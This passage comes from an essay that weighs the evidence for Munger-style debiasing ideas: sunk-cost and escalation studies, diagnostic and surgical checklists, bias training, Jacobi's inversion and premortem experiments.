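Arkes and Blumer's other results vary in quality. They sold theatre season tickets to 54 people at randomly assigned prices. Those who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average for the first five plays, while those who got $2 or $7 off used about 3.3. That fits sunk-cost bias, but the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one. The difference between full-price and discount buyers was significant only on a one-sided test for the first five plays, and not significant for the last five.

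In another question, students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip and $50 for a more enjoyable one on the same weekend. More than half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when a radio station was giving away either trip, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. The students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. That possibility also makes it hard to interpret the later finding that students who had taken economics courses chose the expensive trip about as often as those who had not.

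Arkes and Blumer think people carry on because stopping would look wasteful. The wish to avoid looking wasteful can also stop people from spending. In one question, a printing company could buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. Of the students told that the company had just spent $200,000 on new trucks, 77% would buy the press. Of those told that it had just spent the money on a new press of its own, only 53% would, although the rival's press offered the same percentage improvement in speed in both versions. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, by Zhu and Feldman, repeated three of Arkes's later studies of waste with 659 people and reproduced two of the three effects.

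### Escalation of commitment

Management researchers call persistence with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". The term goes back to a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw. Business students who felt responsible for an investment decision put more money into it when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Staw thought they were trying to justify themselves, an explanation close to Munger's inconsistency-avoidance.

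Researchers have had trouble repeating this result. FORRT's database of replications lists one failure and one mixed outcome in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The failure is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), in which Białek and colleagues found that their 365 participants sensibly invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was registered in advance, found partial support for Staw.

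Meta-analyses give stronger support to both causes. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect, especially in IT projects. According to Leadership IQ's *The Sunk Cost Fallacy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, covering 35 years of research, confirmed that personal responsibility increases escalation. The failed replication still matters, because meta-analyses can be biased towards successful studies, which are more likely to be published. Sunk cost seems the better supported of the two causes, though nearness to completion may explain part of its effect.

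If responsibility does matter, an organisation can have one person start a project and another decide whether to continue it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Reducing the risk of failure, another common recommendation, did not help. Separating the decisions is the kind of institutional antidote Munger liked, but it isn't available to an owner who is risking his own savings and has nobody else to make the decision.

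### Good reasons to continue

An owner who keeps paying may also be right. Suppose he has spent $20 million on a factory that will be worth only $5 million when finished, and finishing it will cost another $4 million. The factory was a bad investment, but finishing it leaves him $1 million better off than abandoning it. If closing the site would cost him $2 million in penalties, he should finish it even if it will be worth only $3 million, because he would then lose $1 million more instead of $2 million.

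Uncertainty can give an owner another reason to keep funding a venture. Suppose $1 million would keep it going for six months, after which there is a one-in-five chance that it will turn out to be worth $10 million. Otherwise he will close it. That chance is worth $2 million on average, more than the $1 million it costs, so he should pay. Four out of five owners who make this decision will lose another million, and someone who hears only about the failures will think they were throwing good money after bad. Munger's examples of ruined men probably include some who made a sound decision like this one and lost.

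Arkes and Blumer mention a similar point by Northcraft and Wolf (1984) about people waiting for a bus. The longer someone has waited, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so it can be reasonable to keep waiting even though the time already spent is a sunk cost. Desai and Chulkov's study of management information systems, *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, separates rational from irrational escalation. Escalation can be rational for a manager whose interests differ from the company's. For example, a manager who will lose her job if a project stops has a good reason to keep spending the company's money on it. The owner in Munger's example doesn't have this reason, because the assets are his.

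Poker is a good way to learn these distinctions. If the pot holds $100 and it costs $20 to stay in the hand, a player should stay if his chance of winning is better than one in six. How much of the $100 he put in himself doesn't matter. A player who learns this will fold many hands he has already paid for, but he will also put in more money when the odds justify it. Poker is an appealing remedy for Munger's owner, although none of these experiments tested whether poker players escalate less.

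### Ten biases out of seventeen

Munger's theory would matter most if ordinary people had many biases at once, and they do, according to *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2019). Stango and Zinman tested 845 Americans from a panel designed to represent the country, and repeated the tests about three years later. The tests covered 17 biases, including present bias, loss aversion, overconfidence, limited memory and the gambler's fallacy, but not sunk-cost bias. The typical person showed 10. In a 2020 paper with the same main title, Stango and Zinman add that someone at the fifth percentile showed 6 and that nobody showed all 17.

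People with more biases were worse off financially. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two biases, was associated with a 22–30% lower score for objective financial condition and a 26–43% lower score for how people rated their own finances. These differences remained after Stango and Zinman controlled for cognitive skills, personality, patience, attitude to risk and demographics. But these are correlations, and money trouble could make people do worse on the tests. The researchers had also chosen many of the biases because earlier work linked them to financial decisions.

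These results don't show that the biases act together. Suppose each bias costs a person $500 a year through a different kind of mistake, such as forgetting to pay bills, overestimating his skill at picking shares, or underestimating how fast his debts grow. Someone with 12 biases would lose $1,000 a year more than someone with 10, even if no two biases ever affected the same decision. The main analysis also gives no sign that the harm comes from many biases accumulating, because a count of only two, limited attention and limited memory, was at least as strongly related to outcomes as the full count.

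Someone with 10 of the 17 biases may also lack the ones that matter for a given decision. If all 17 were equally common and unrelated, that person would have about a one-in-three chance of having two specific biases, and about a 9% chance of having four specific ones. Related biases would occur together more often, but Stango and Zinman found an average correlation of only 0.13 between pairs, rising to 0.25 within groups of similar biases, and no single underlying trait that accounted for them all.

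Even when two biases affect the same decision, they may oppose each other. Overconfidence might tempt someone to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, while loss aversion makes him keep the money in the bank. His score would count both biases against him, even though his loss aversion may have offset his overconfidence. To find a confluence, researchers would have to measure the relevant biases in many people beforehand, then observe those people making the same decision, such as whether to pay for another year of a failing business.

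## Checklists in medical diagnosis and surgery

If going through Munger's list like a pilot's checklist prevents errors of judgement, it ought to work in medicine, where doctors make serious judgements under pressure and researchers can often find out later who was right. Doctors have tried two kinds of checklist. One reminds them of the ways thinking goes wrong, as Munger's does, and the other lists diseases to consider or things to do.

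### Six causes per mistake

For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into three groups. "No-fault" causes were outside anyone's control, such as a disease with very unusual symptoms. System-related causes included bad procedures and poor communication. Cognitive causes were mistakes in gathering or interpreting information.

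Seven errors had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 system-related or cognitive factors, or 5.9 per case, which is almost exactly the number of tendencies Munger found in the airliner tests. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. In Munger's terms, this is doubt-avoidance followed by inconsistency-avoidance.

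The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because many of the 548 factors were not habits of mind. An inefficient way of passing on test results, for example, would count as a factor. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the 100 errors, cognitive factors to 74, and both to 46. Graber and colleagues say that errors typically involve both, but fewer than half of those in their sample did.

The number of causes found per error also depends on how researchers count them. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a study of 181 errors that led to malpractice claims, found a median of three contributing factors per error. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* found one, because the researchers had decided to give each error a single root cause. The kinds of cause differ between studies too. Graber and colleagues rarely blamed a lack of knowledge, whereas the reviewers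 of the malpractice claims blamed it in 48% of cases.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found diagnostic errors in 52 of them. The most frequent contributing factor, in 40 of the 52, was failure to consider the correct diagnosis, which explains little because it nearly restates the error.

Munger's theory needs to be tested against correct diagnoses. If reviewers examined 100 of them and found an average of 5.5 factors in each, then multiple factors would be normal in medical work and would do little to explain the errors. An average of two would give his theory real support. The reviewers must also not know which diagnoses were right, to avoid the hindsight bias in Laura Zwaan's experiment.

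In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, observers recorded the cognitive errors interns made while treating simulated emergencies. They found errors in every session, but the interns still reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of 67. Anchoring, or sticking to a first impression, was associated with slower diagnoses, and confirmation bias had a borderline association with wrong ones. Some biases may therefore do harm, but finding a few in a case is little help in predicting the outcome.

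### Telling doctors to watch for biases

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases that may affect diagnosis, compared with the 25 tendencies on Munger's list. He proposed teaching doctors "cognitive forcing strategies", in which they monitor their own thinking, identify a bias that might be affecting it and take a deliberate step to counter it. Munger recommended a very similar approach.

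Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested these strategies on 191 senior medical students in Canada. Eight groups of students took a 90-minute seminar with worked cases, practice and feedback, while three later groups were given that time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: stopping the search after finding one problem, and choosing a common disease because it comes easily to mind. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed six test cases hidden in their end-of-course examination.

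| | Trained (145 students) | Untrained (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Of those who looked, found it | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The third row shows that students in both groups saw second problems that didn't exist. A doctor who has learned always to keep looking may also find problems that aren't there, and then order tests or treatment for them.

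The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, but a 90-minute seminar that prevented one misdiagnosis in 20 would still be worthwhile. The students weren't randomly assigned. In the two cases with no second problem, 77% of the trained students got the main diagnosis right, against 55% of the others, so the trained groups may have been stronger to begin with.

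Sherbino and colleagues offer several explanations for the result. Beginners may not yet have the quick intuitions that these strategies are supposed to correct. The students may already have been thinking as hard as they could. Or the whole diagnosis of the problem may be wrong, and errors may not come mainly from fast thinking. In other research of theirs, doctors taking a licensing examination were less accurate on the cases they spent longer on. (People probably spend longer on cases they find hard, so that result doesn't show that slowing down hurts.)

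In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a reminder given at the moment of decision rather than three weeks beforehand, and it did not improve scores. The reminder was a list of four questions called SLOW: Are you sure? What is lacking in the data? What if the opposite were true? What is the worst case? The researchers designed ten cases, each to trigger a particular bias, and a website randomly assigned medical students and doctors to solve them with or without the list. People who used the list got 2.8 cases right on average, and people who didn't got 3.1.

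About three-quarters of the 300 volunteers gave up or rushed through, so the researchers had 76 usable participants instead of the 168 they wanted. They reasonably warn that the trial may have been too small. But they had planned it around an improvement of 10%, or about one more correct answer in ten cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the list to 0.45 more. Among people who finished, the result is therefore evidence against an improvement that large, but not against a small one.

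The list didn't slow people down much either. Users took about 24½ minutes and the others took about 22½, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some users may have clicked through the questions just to reach the next case.

In separate interviews, other doctors and students solved the cases aloud. They liked the list and felt that it made them more thoughtful. The researchers thought the participants' plans for the patient became safer even when the diagnosis didn't improve, a possibility that deserves a proper test. But people who feel that a checklist helps them think more clearly may be no more accurate than before, which is a good reason to be careful with Munger's testimony about his own checklists.

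Other trials had better results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a randomised trial by Jenkins found that mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors diagnosing bipolar disorder in written cases about children. Doctors use another checklist, TWED, to consider threats to life or limb, other possible diagnoses, the evidence, and their own state, such as tiredness or anger. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, report that students using TWED scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, compared with 12.5 for students without it. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement.

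Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After the researchers removed three studies that had first trained people with the tool, the average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a doctor from the middle of the range to ahead of about 58% of colleagues who had no tool. This is small, but it could matter a good deal across millions of diagnoses. The figure covers reasoning tools in general, not lists of biases alone. The researchers could not identify any factor that made a tool work better.

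Guided reflection has done best. The doctor typically writes down the findings for and against a diagnosis, then does the same for the alternatives. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of 44 studies, estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations. PSNet's *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (2016) summarises a review by Lambe and colleagues that found consistent improvements from both reflection and cognitive forcing, so reviewers don't all read the evidence the same way. Reflection sends the doctor back to the patient's symptoms and test results, where she may find much more than she would by checking her own mind against a list of biases.

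### Naming the disease instead

A simpler way to stop a doctor from overlooking a disease is to give her a list that includes it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to three groups and had them diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one in three of the six cases. Another was told only to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and a control group just gave a final answer.

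| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to list alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| Disease list with the right answer on it | 75% | 73 |
| Disease list without the right answer | 43% | 68 |

The instruction to think of alternatives, which resembles an item on a bias checklist, made no clear difference. The disease list raised accuracy from 49% to 75% when it contained the right disease. When it didn't, accuracy was 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a list does more good than harm if it includes the right disease at least 19% of the time (0.19 × 75 + 0.81 × 43 ≈ 49). Any competent list should manage that for common complaints.

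The confidence scores are more troubling because students with a list were surer of their answers whether or not it contained the right one, even though Kämmer and colleagues had warned them that it might not. Someone who checks a problem against all 25 of Munger's tendencies could gain the same false confidence if its cause isn't among them.

Two studies have compared the two kinds of list, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diseases improved medical students' accuracy in difficult cases, but a general debiasing list did not help in either difficult or easy cases. Using a checklist made students less accurate in the easy cases. Sibbald and colleagues compared a debiasing list with a list of steps for reading an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and found no overall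 benefit from either.

That second result was surprising because the electrocardiogram list had worked well before. AHRQ reports that in a 2013 study, trainee cardiologists averaged 0.39 errors with the list and 1.04 without it. Researchers had tested only one disease list in AHRQ's table in a real clinic, with primary care doctors, and it also made no significant difference.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of studies. Lists that included tasks, such as taking a history or measuring the heart rate, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while lists aimed at thinking did so in four of ten. With so few studies, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a list could count as both kinds. Study design seems to matter at least as much. Four of the five before-and-after studies found an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did.

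In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argue that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while exercises that reorganise their medical knowledge bring small but consistent benefits. Norman also worked on the trial of the 90-minute seminar, so his view isn't independent of that research. Missing knowledge is also a poor explanation for the failure of SLOW, because O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote their cases to need no advanced knowledge. Still, doctors can't think of a disease they have never learned about, however carefully they check their own reasoning. Munger met the same limit with the biased engineers, since spotting their bias didn't tell him what to build.

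### Nineteen checks in an operating theatre

The most famous medical checklist, the World Health Organization's 19-item list for surgery, doesn't mention biases. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, allergies and the site of the operation. Before the first cut, they introduce themselves by name and role, confirm that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour, and discuss what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete.

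Major complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario created a much larger test when it made its hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

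| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Outpatient surgery, before | 10% | 61% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Complications hardly changed in Ontario, and the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The confidence interval runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the results rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the first study but don't show that the checklist was useless.

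One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes doubts about these figures from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. The figures come from early 2013, more than two years after the last hospital in the study had adopted its list, so they are weak evidence of what teams did in the months that Urbach and colleagues measured.

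Training may have differed too. Haynes and colleagues required a local investigator to lead the work at each hospital, told the hospitals about their weak points and visited every site. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies found effects as large as Haynes's only when the checklist came with team training or was part of a bigger safety programme. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used special training or an educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the keener ones, did no better than the rest.

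Ontario's patients also had less to gain from checklists, since most went home the same day and about a fifth of the operations were on eyes. But this can't be the full explanation, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which again was not a significant change.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit, since it had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. If the additional 22.5% of patients had the average 11% risk of complications, preventing every one of their complications would have lowered the overall rate by about 2.5 points, but it fell by four. Some of the difference may have come from patients who received five steps instead of three, which this measure would miss. The checklist may also have changed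 how the team worked together, as Haynes and colleagues expected. Or complications may have fallen partly for reasons unrelated to the checklist, such as staff knowing they were being watched.

In 2015 Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported a Norwegian trial that introduced the surgical checklist to the surgical specialties of two hospitals one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the trial's design makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to other causes. Deaths also fell, but not significantly when the two hospitals were combined. The surgical checklist, when people actually carry it out, therefore has better evidence behind it than any list of biases.

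### Who can see that it is done

A sponge count has a definite answer, and anyone in the room can ask for it. If the surgeon forgets the antibiotic, the nurse or the anaesthetist can stop him without knowing whether he was tired or overconfident. But only the person whose judgement is in doubt can answer an item such as "Am I clinging to my first impression?", and he has to use that same judgement to answer it.

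People answer such questions badly. In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people think they are less prone to biases than others are, and named this failing the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, students who had rated themselves better than average then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Nearly two-thirds still insisted that their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest. When Irene Scopelliti and colleagues studied the blind spot in 2015, only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than the average person.

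Neither intelligence nor a medical degree seems to protect people from bias. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability were at least as blind to their own biases as everyone else. *The development and validation of the clinicians’ awareness towards cognitive errors (CATChES)* notes that clinicians are as prone to cognitive errors as anyone, although they may believe otherwise.

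Munger's comparison with pilots leaves out an important difference between kinds of error. A pilot checking the flaps can see whether the lever is in the right position. AHRQ distinguishes errors of execution, in which somebody fails to carry out a good plan, from errors of planning, in which the plan itself is wrong. Surgical checklists mostly catch errors of execution. A wrong diagnosis is usually an error of planning, and so are most of the blunders that interested Munger.

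Some of the tendencies Munger lists can be turned into questions that other people can answer. A person can sincerely answer no to "Is the incentive affecting me?", as the surgeon who kept removing healthy gall bladders would have. But "Who gets paid if we operate?" has a factual answer, and the pathology laboratory could have provided more facts by counting the normal gall bladders he sent. Having everyone write down a view before the meeting makes social proof visible. Such questions are much harder to find for denial or excessive self-regard.

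The blind spot also suggests that the list should help people find other people's biases more than their own. Munger's best story about using it, the one with the engineers, is about detecting somebody else's bias. A company could give the list to a colleague with no stake in the decision, though someone assigned to find biases will probably report some whether or not they exist.

Visibility isn't enough by itself, as Ontario's experience may show. Ticking a form is also a visible action, and hospitals that have to publish their compliance have a strong incentive to get forms ticked.

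### Training with practice and feedback

Munger's hope that people can learn to resist a tendency has better support from outside medicine. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched an educational video about three biases. One set of three was the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their situation. The games let players make biased decisions, showed each player how they had gone wrong, and gave them more practice.

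The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos, which taught the same material without personal feedback, reduced bias by about 19% at both times. People also improved on types of problem the training had not covered. These are respectable effects for a single session, and the blind spot can evidently be reduced. But Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with the largest blind spots learned least from training.

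Doing better on a bias test does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported a study of 290 graduate students who played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias. Because of their timetables, some played it before working on a business case and others afterwards. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the game. Those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggested that they had tested that hypothesis in a less one-sided way.

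This is probably the best evidence for Munger's claim. The students had no list to consult and no reminder to look out for bias, but many seem to have applied the lesson to a different kind of problem. However, the evidence covers only one bias and one case, and the order in which students trained depended on timetables rather than random assignment.

In 2021 Hans Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had checked whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to different tasks and settings. They found 12, of which 11 used games. All 12 looked at whether the effects lasted, but only one looked at whether they carried over. The reviewers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

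The Canadian seminar also included practice and feedback, but the instructor gave the feedback to the group after revealing the correct diagnosis, so a student might not notice that she had made the error herself. By contrast, the games showed each player their own errors. Diagnosis may also be harder to improve, since a doctor has to know which diseases could fit the facts as well as how to weigh them.

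Medical opinion on diagnostic checklists remains divided. In 2020 AHRQ judged them not ready for clinical use and warned that they take time and can lead doctors to order more tests. Two years later Staal and colleagues thought that reasoning tools could become routine because of their small average gain. More recently, *Toward Safer Diagnoses* said checklists could prevent premature closure but also noted their drawbacks, and *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* still recommended teaching students about biases, citing the first, successful TWED study. For now, a list of biases looks like an inexpensive aid with a small and unreliable effect on diagnosis, and a doctor with only ten minutes would do better to spend them on the findings that don't fit the diagnosis.

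*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations, and reports calls for systematic feedback on whether diagnoses turned out to be right. Many doctors never hear what happened to a patient they sent home. Johnson & Johnson gave its managers this kind of feedback by requiring them to revisit old acquisitions. The review also notes that clinicians have few incentives to adopt such feedback, and Munger would have told them to start with the incentives.

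## Imagining failure in advance: tests of inversion

To use a list of biases, people have to inspect their own thinking, which they do badly. Inversion may avoid that weakness because people think about the problem from the other end instead. Munger used the word for several practices. Three of them are definite enough to test, though evidence that one works isn't evidence for the other two. One is to imagine failure and then avoid its causes, as he did when he told schoolboys how to be miserable. Another is to argue against what you already believe, a habit he admired in Darwin. The third is to start from a goal and work back to what must happen first, as he did in his Coca-Cola exercise, which started from a company worth $2 trillion.

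### What Jacobi inverted

In his graduation speech, Munger (1986) said that Carl Jacobi (1804–1851) was known for constantly repeating "Invert, always invert". The phrase is popular in finance, but the evidence that Jacobi used it is poor. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, traced the German version, "Man muss immer umkehren", to an article that the American mathematician Edward Van Vleck published in October 1916, and found nothing earlier. Van Vleck, writing 65 years after Jacobi's death, gave no source and wrote only that Jacobi "is said to have" taught his students the rule. Molinsky thinks the phrase may not be Jacobi's.

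Jacobi did invert something, though. Van Vleck's example is his work on elliptic integrals, such as

u = ∫₀ˣ dt / √((1 − t²)(1 − k²t²))

This formula can describe a swinging pendulum. Here x measures how far the pendulum has moved from its lowest point, u is the time it has taken in suitable units, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how wide the swing is. The integral gives the time the pendulum takes to reach a given position. Jacobi inverted the relation by treating x as a function of u, which gives the pendulum's position at a given time.

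The turned-round question is much easier to work with. A pendulum passes the same position over and over, so one position corresponds to endlessly many times, but each time corresponds to only one position. For very small swings, k is close to 0 and the integral becomes u = arcsin x. Turned round, that is x = sin u, the ordinary sine wave, and few people would choose to do trigonometry with the arcsine instead. For wider swings, Jacobi got a new function that also repeats like a wave. If u can be a complex number, the function repeats in a second direction too, a regularity that is hard to see in the integral. (Niels Abel made the same move independently at about the same time.)

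Munger's usual inversion swaps a goal for its opposite, which loses information that Jacobi kept by swapping the known and the unknown in one exact relation. Someone who learns that heavy drinking ruins lives can't conclude that sober people will have good ones. Avoiding one cause of failure does less to prevent failure when there are many other causes. Of Munger's three practices, working backward from a goal is the closest to what Jacobi did, and imagining failure, the one that made the phrase famous among investors, is further away.

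### A premortem at a bakery

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article. The technique turns Munger's advice about failure into a procedure for a team. Collins divides it into five steps in *The premortem*.

Suppose a bakery owner wants to start delivering bread to restaurants. She would spend $120,000 on a larger oven and a van, sign up 40 restaurants and make a $60 weekly profit from each. Over 50 weeks that comes to $120,000, so the investment would pay for itself in about a year.

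She first briefs her staff on the plan. Then she tells them to imagine that a year has passed and the delivery business has failed spectacularly. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of, including the ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. The owner reads out one reason from her list, the others do the same in turn, and they keep going round until she has recorded every reason. Finally, she goes through the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

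| Who | Why the business failed | What the owner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A rival undercut her prices | Asks restaurants for six-month contracts |
| Driver | Restaurants want bread by 10 a.m., and one van can reach only 25 of them by then | Starts with 25 restaurants |
| Bookkeeper | Restaurants paid after eight weeks, and the cash for flour and wages ran out | Arranges credit before starting |
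| Head baker | He fell ill, and nobody else could run the new oven | Trains a second baker |

With 25 restaurants she would clear $75,000 in the first 50 weeks and need 80 weeks to recover her money. She may still go ahead, but she would now be basing the decision on different figures.

The driver probably knew about the 10 a.m. problem before the meeting. Ordinarily he would have had to tell his employer that her plan was bad, but once she has announced that it failed, he is only helping to explain why. Having the staff write their lists separately also protects them from social proof. Klein's rule that the manager reads first still allows her authority some influence over the discussion, though by then everyone has written a list.

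Klein's own examples are of this kind. In a military project to build software for planning air campaigns, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. In another organisation, the premortem brought up a corporate review that the project needed to be ready for, which nobody had mentioned at a 90-minute kickoff meeting. These stories come from the method's inventor, so they show how it can help but not how often it does.

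### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supported his proposal with a single 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Writers still repeat the figure. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), for example, offers it as a reason for designers to run premortems.

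Mitchell and her colleagues had asked people to explain events, varying whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. As Collins points out, the 30% refers to the increase in the number of reasons people gave when the event was certain, and the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. A team that lists 13 causes of failure instead of ten has done 30% better by this measure, even if neither list includes the true cause.

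Certainty about the event mattered, but its timing made little difference. The useful part of Klein's instruction is therefore probably "it has failed" rather than "a year from now", so the premortem deliberately uses hindsight bias. A team that pretends to know how its project ended may find causes it would otherwise have missed, but it may also overestimate the chance of failure.

### Does it improve anything besides the list?

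Most experiments on the premortem have measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a plan for locking down against H1N1 flu, each using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone did. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most among those who had done the premortem.

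Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, separated the effect of imagining failure from the effect of being certain about the outcome. Fifty-three students read a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. Some imagined that it had completely failed, others that it had completely succeeded, and a third group did an unrelated task. Only imagining failure, known as a premortem, lowered confidence in the plan compared with the unrelated task. So certainty may help people produce explanations, but they have to imagine a plan failing to become less sure of it. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people working alone lost about as much confidence as people who also discussed the plan in groups.

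Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the flu plan or the security plan, so nobody knows whether the students' doubts made their judgements more accurate. A procedure that made people more pessimistic about every plan would also have lowered their confidence.

David Gallop and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Experts scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more good risks and proposed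 better changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed serious problems. The premortem teams identified more of those problems. This is better evidence than a drop in confidence, because the researchers could compare the imagined failures with problems that had actually occurred. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo scenario.

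Another test measured how well people carried out their plans. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, planning them either with a premortem or with the military's standard review. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. Follow-up experiments compared the premortem with imagining a worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their own groups' engineering plans, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons for failure and solutions. Among 82 people given an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Part of the benefit may therefore come from any structured prompt to consider what could go wrong.

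The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), is less encouraging. Its 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more to improve their results, such as by researching or updating their predictions.

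The participants were each thinking about their own performance, so they had nobody like the driver to raise an awkward fact. At the bakery, the owner was the one who blamed a rival's prices. A simple precaution would be to ask each person for at least one reason for the failure that the team could have done something about. The experiments didn't test this, but it follows fairly directly from what went wrong. As Collins says, there is little academic research on the premortem, and its strongest result so far concerns finding risks rather than making more successful decisions.

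### Arguing the other side

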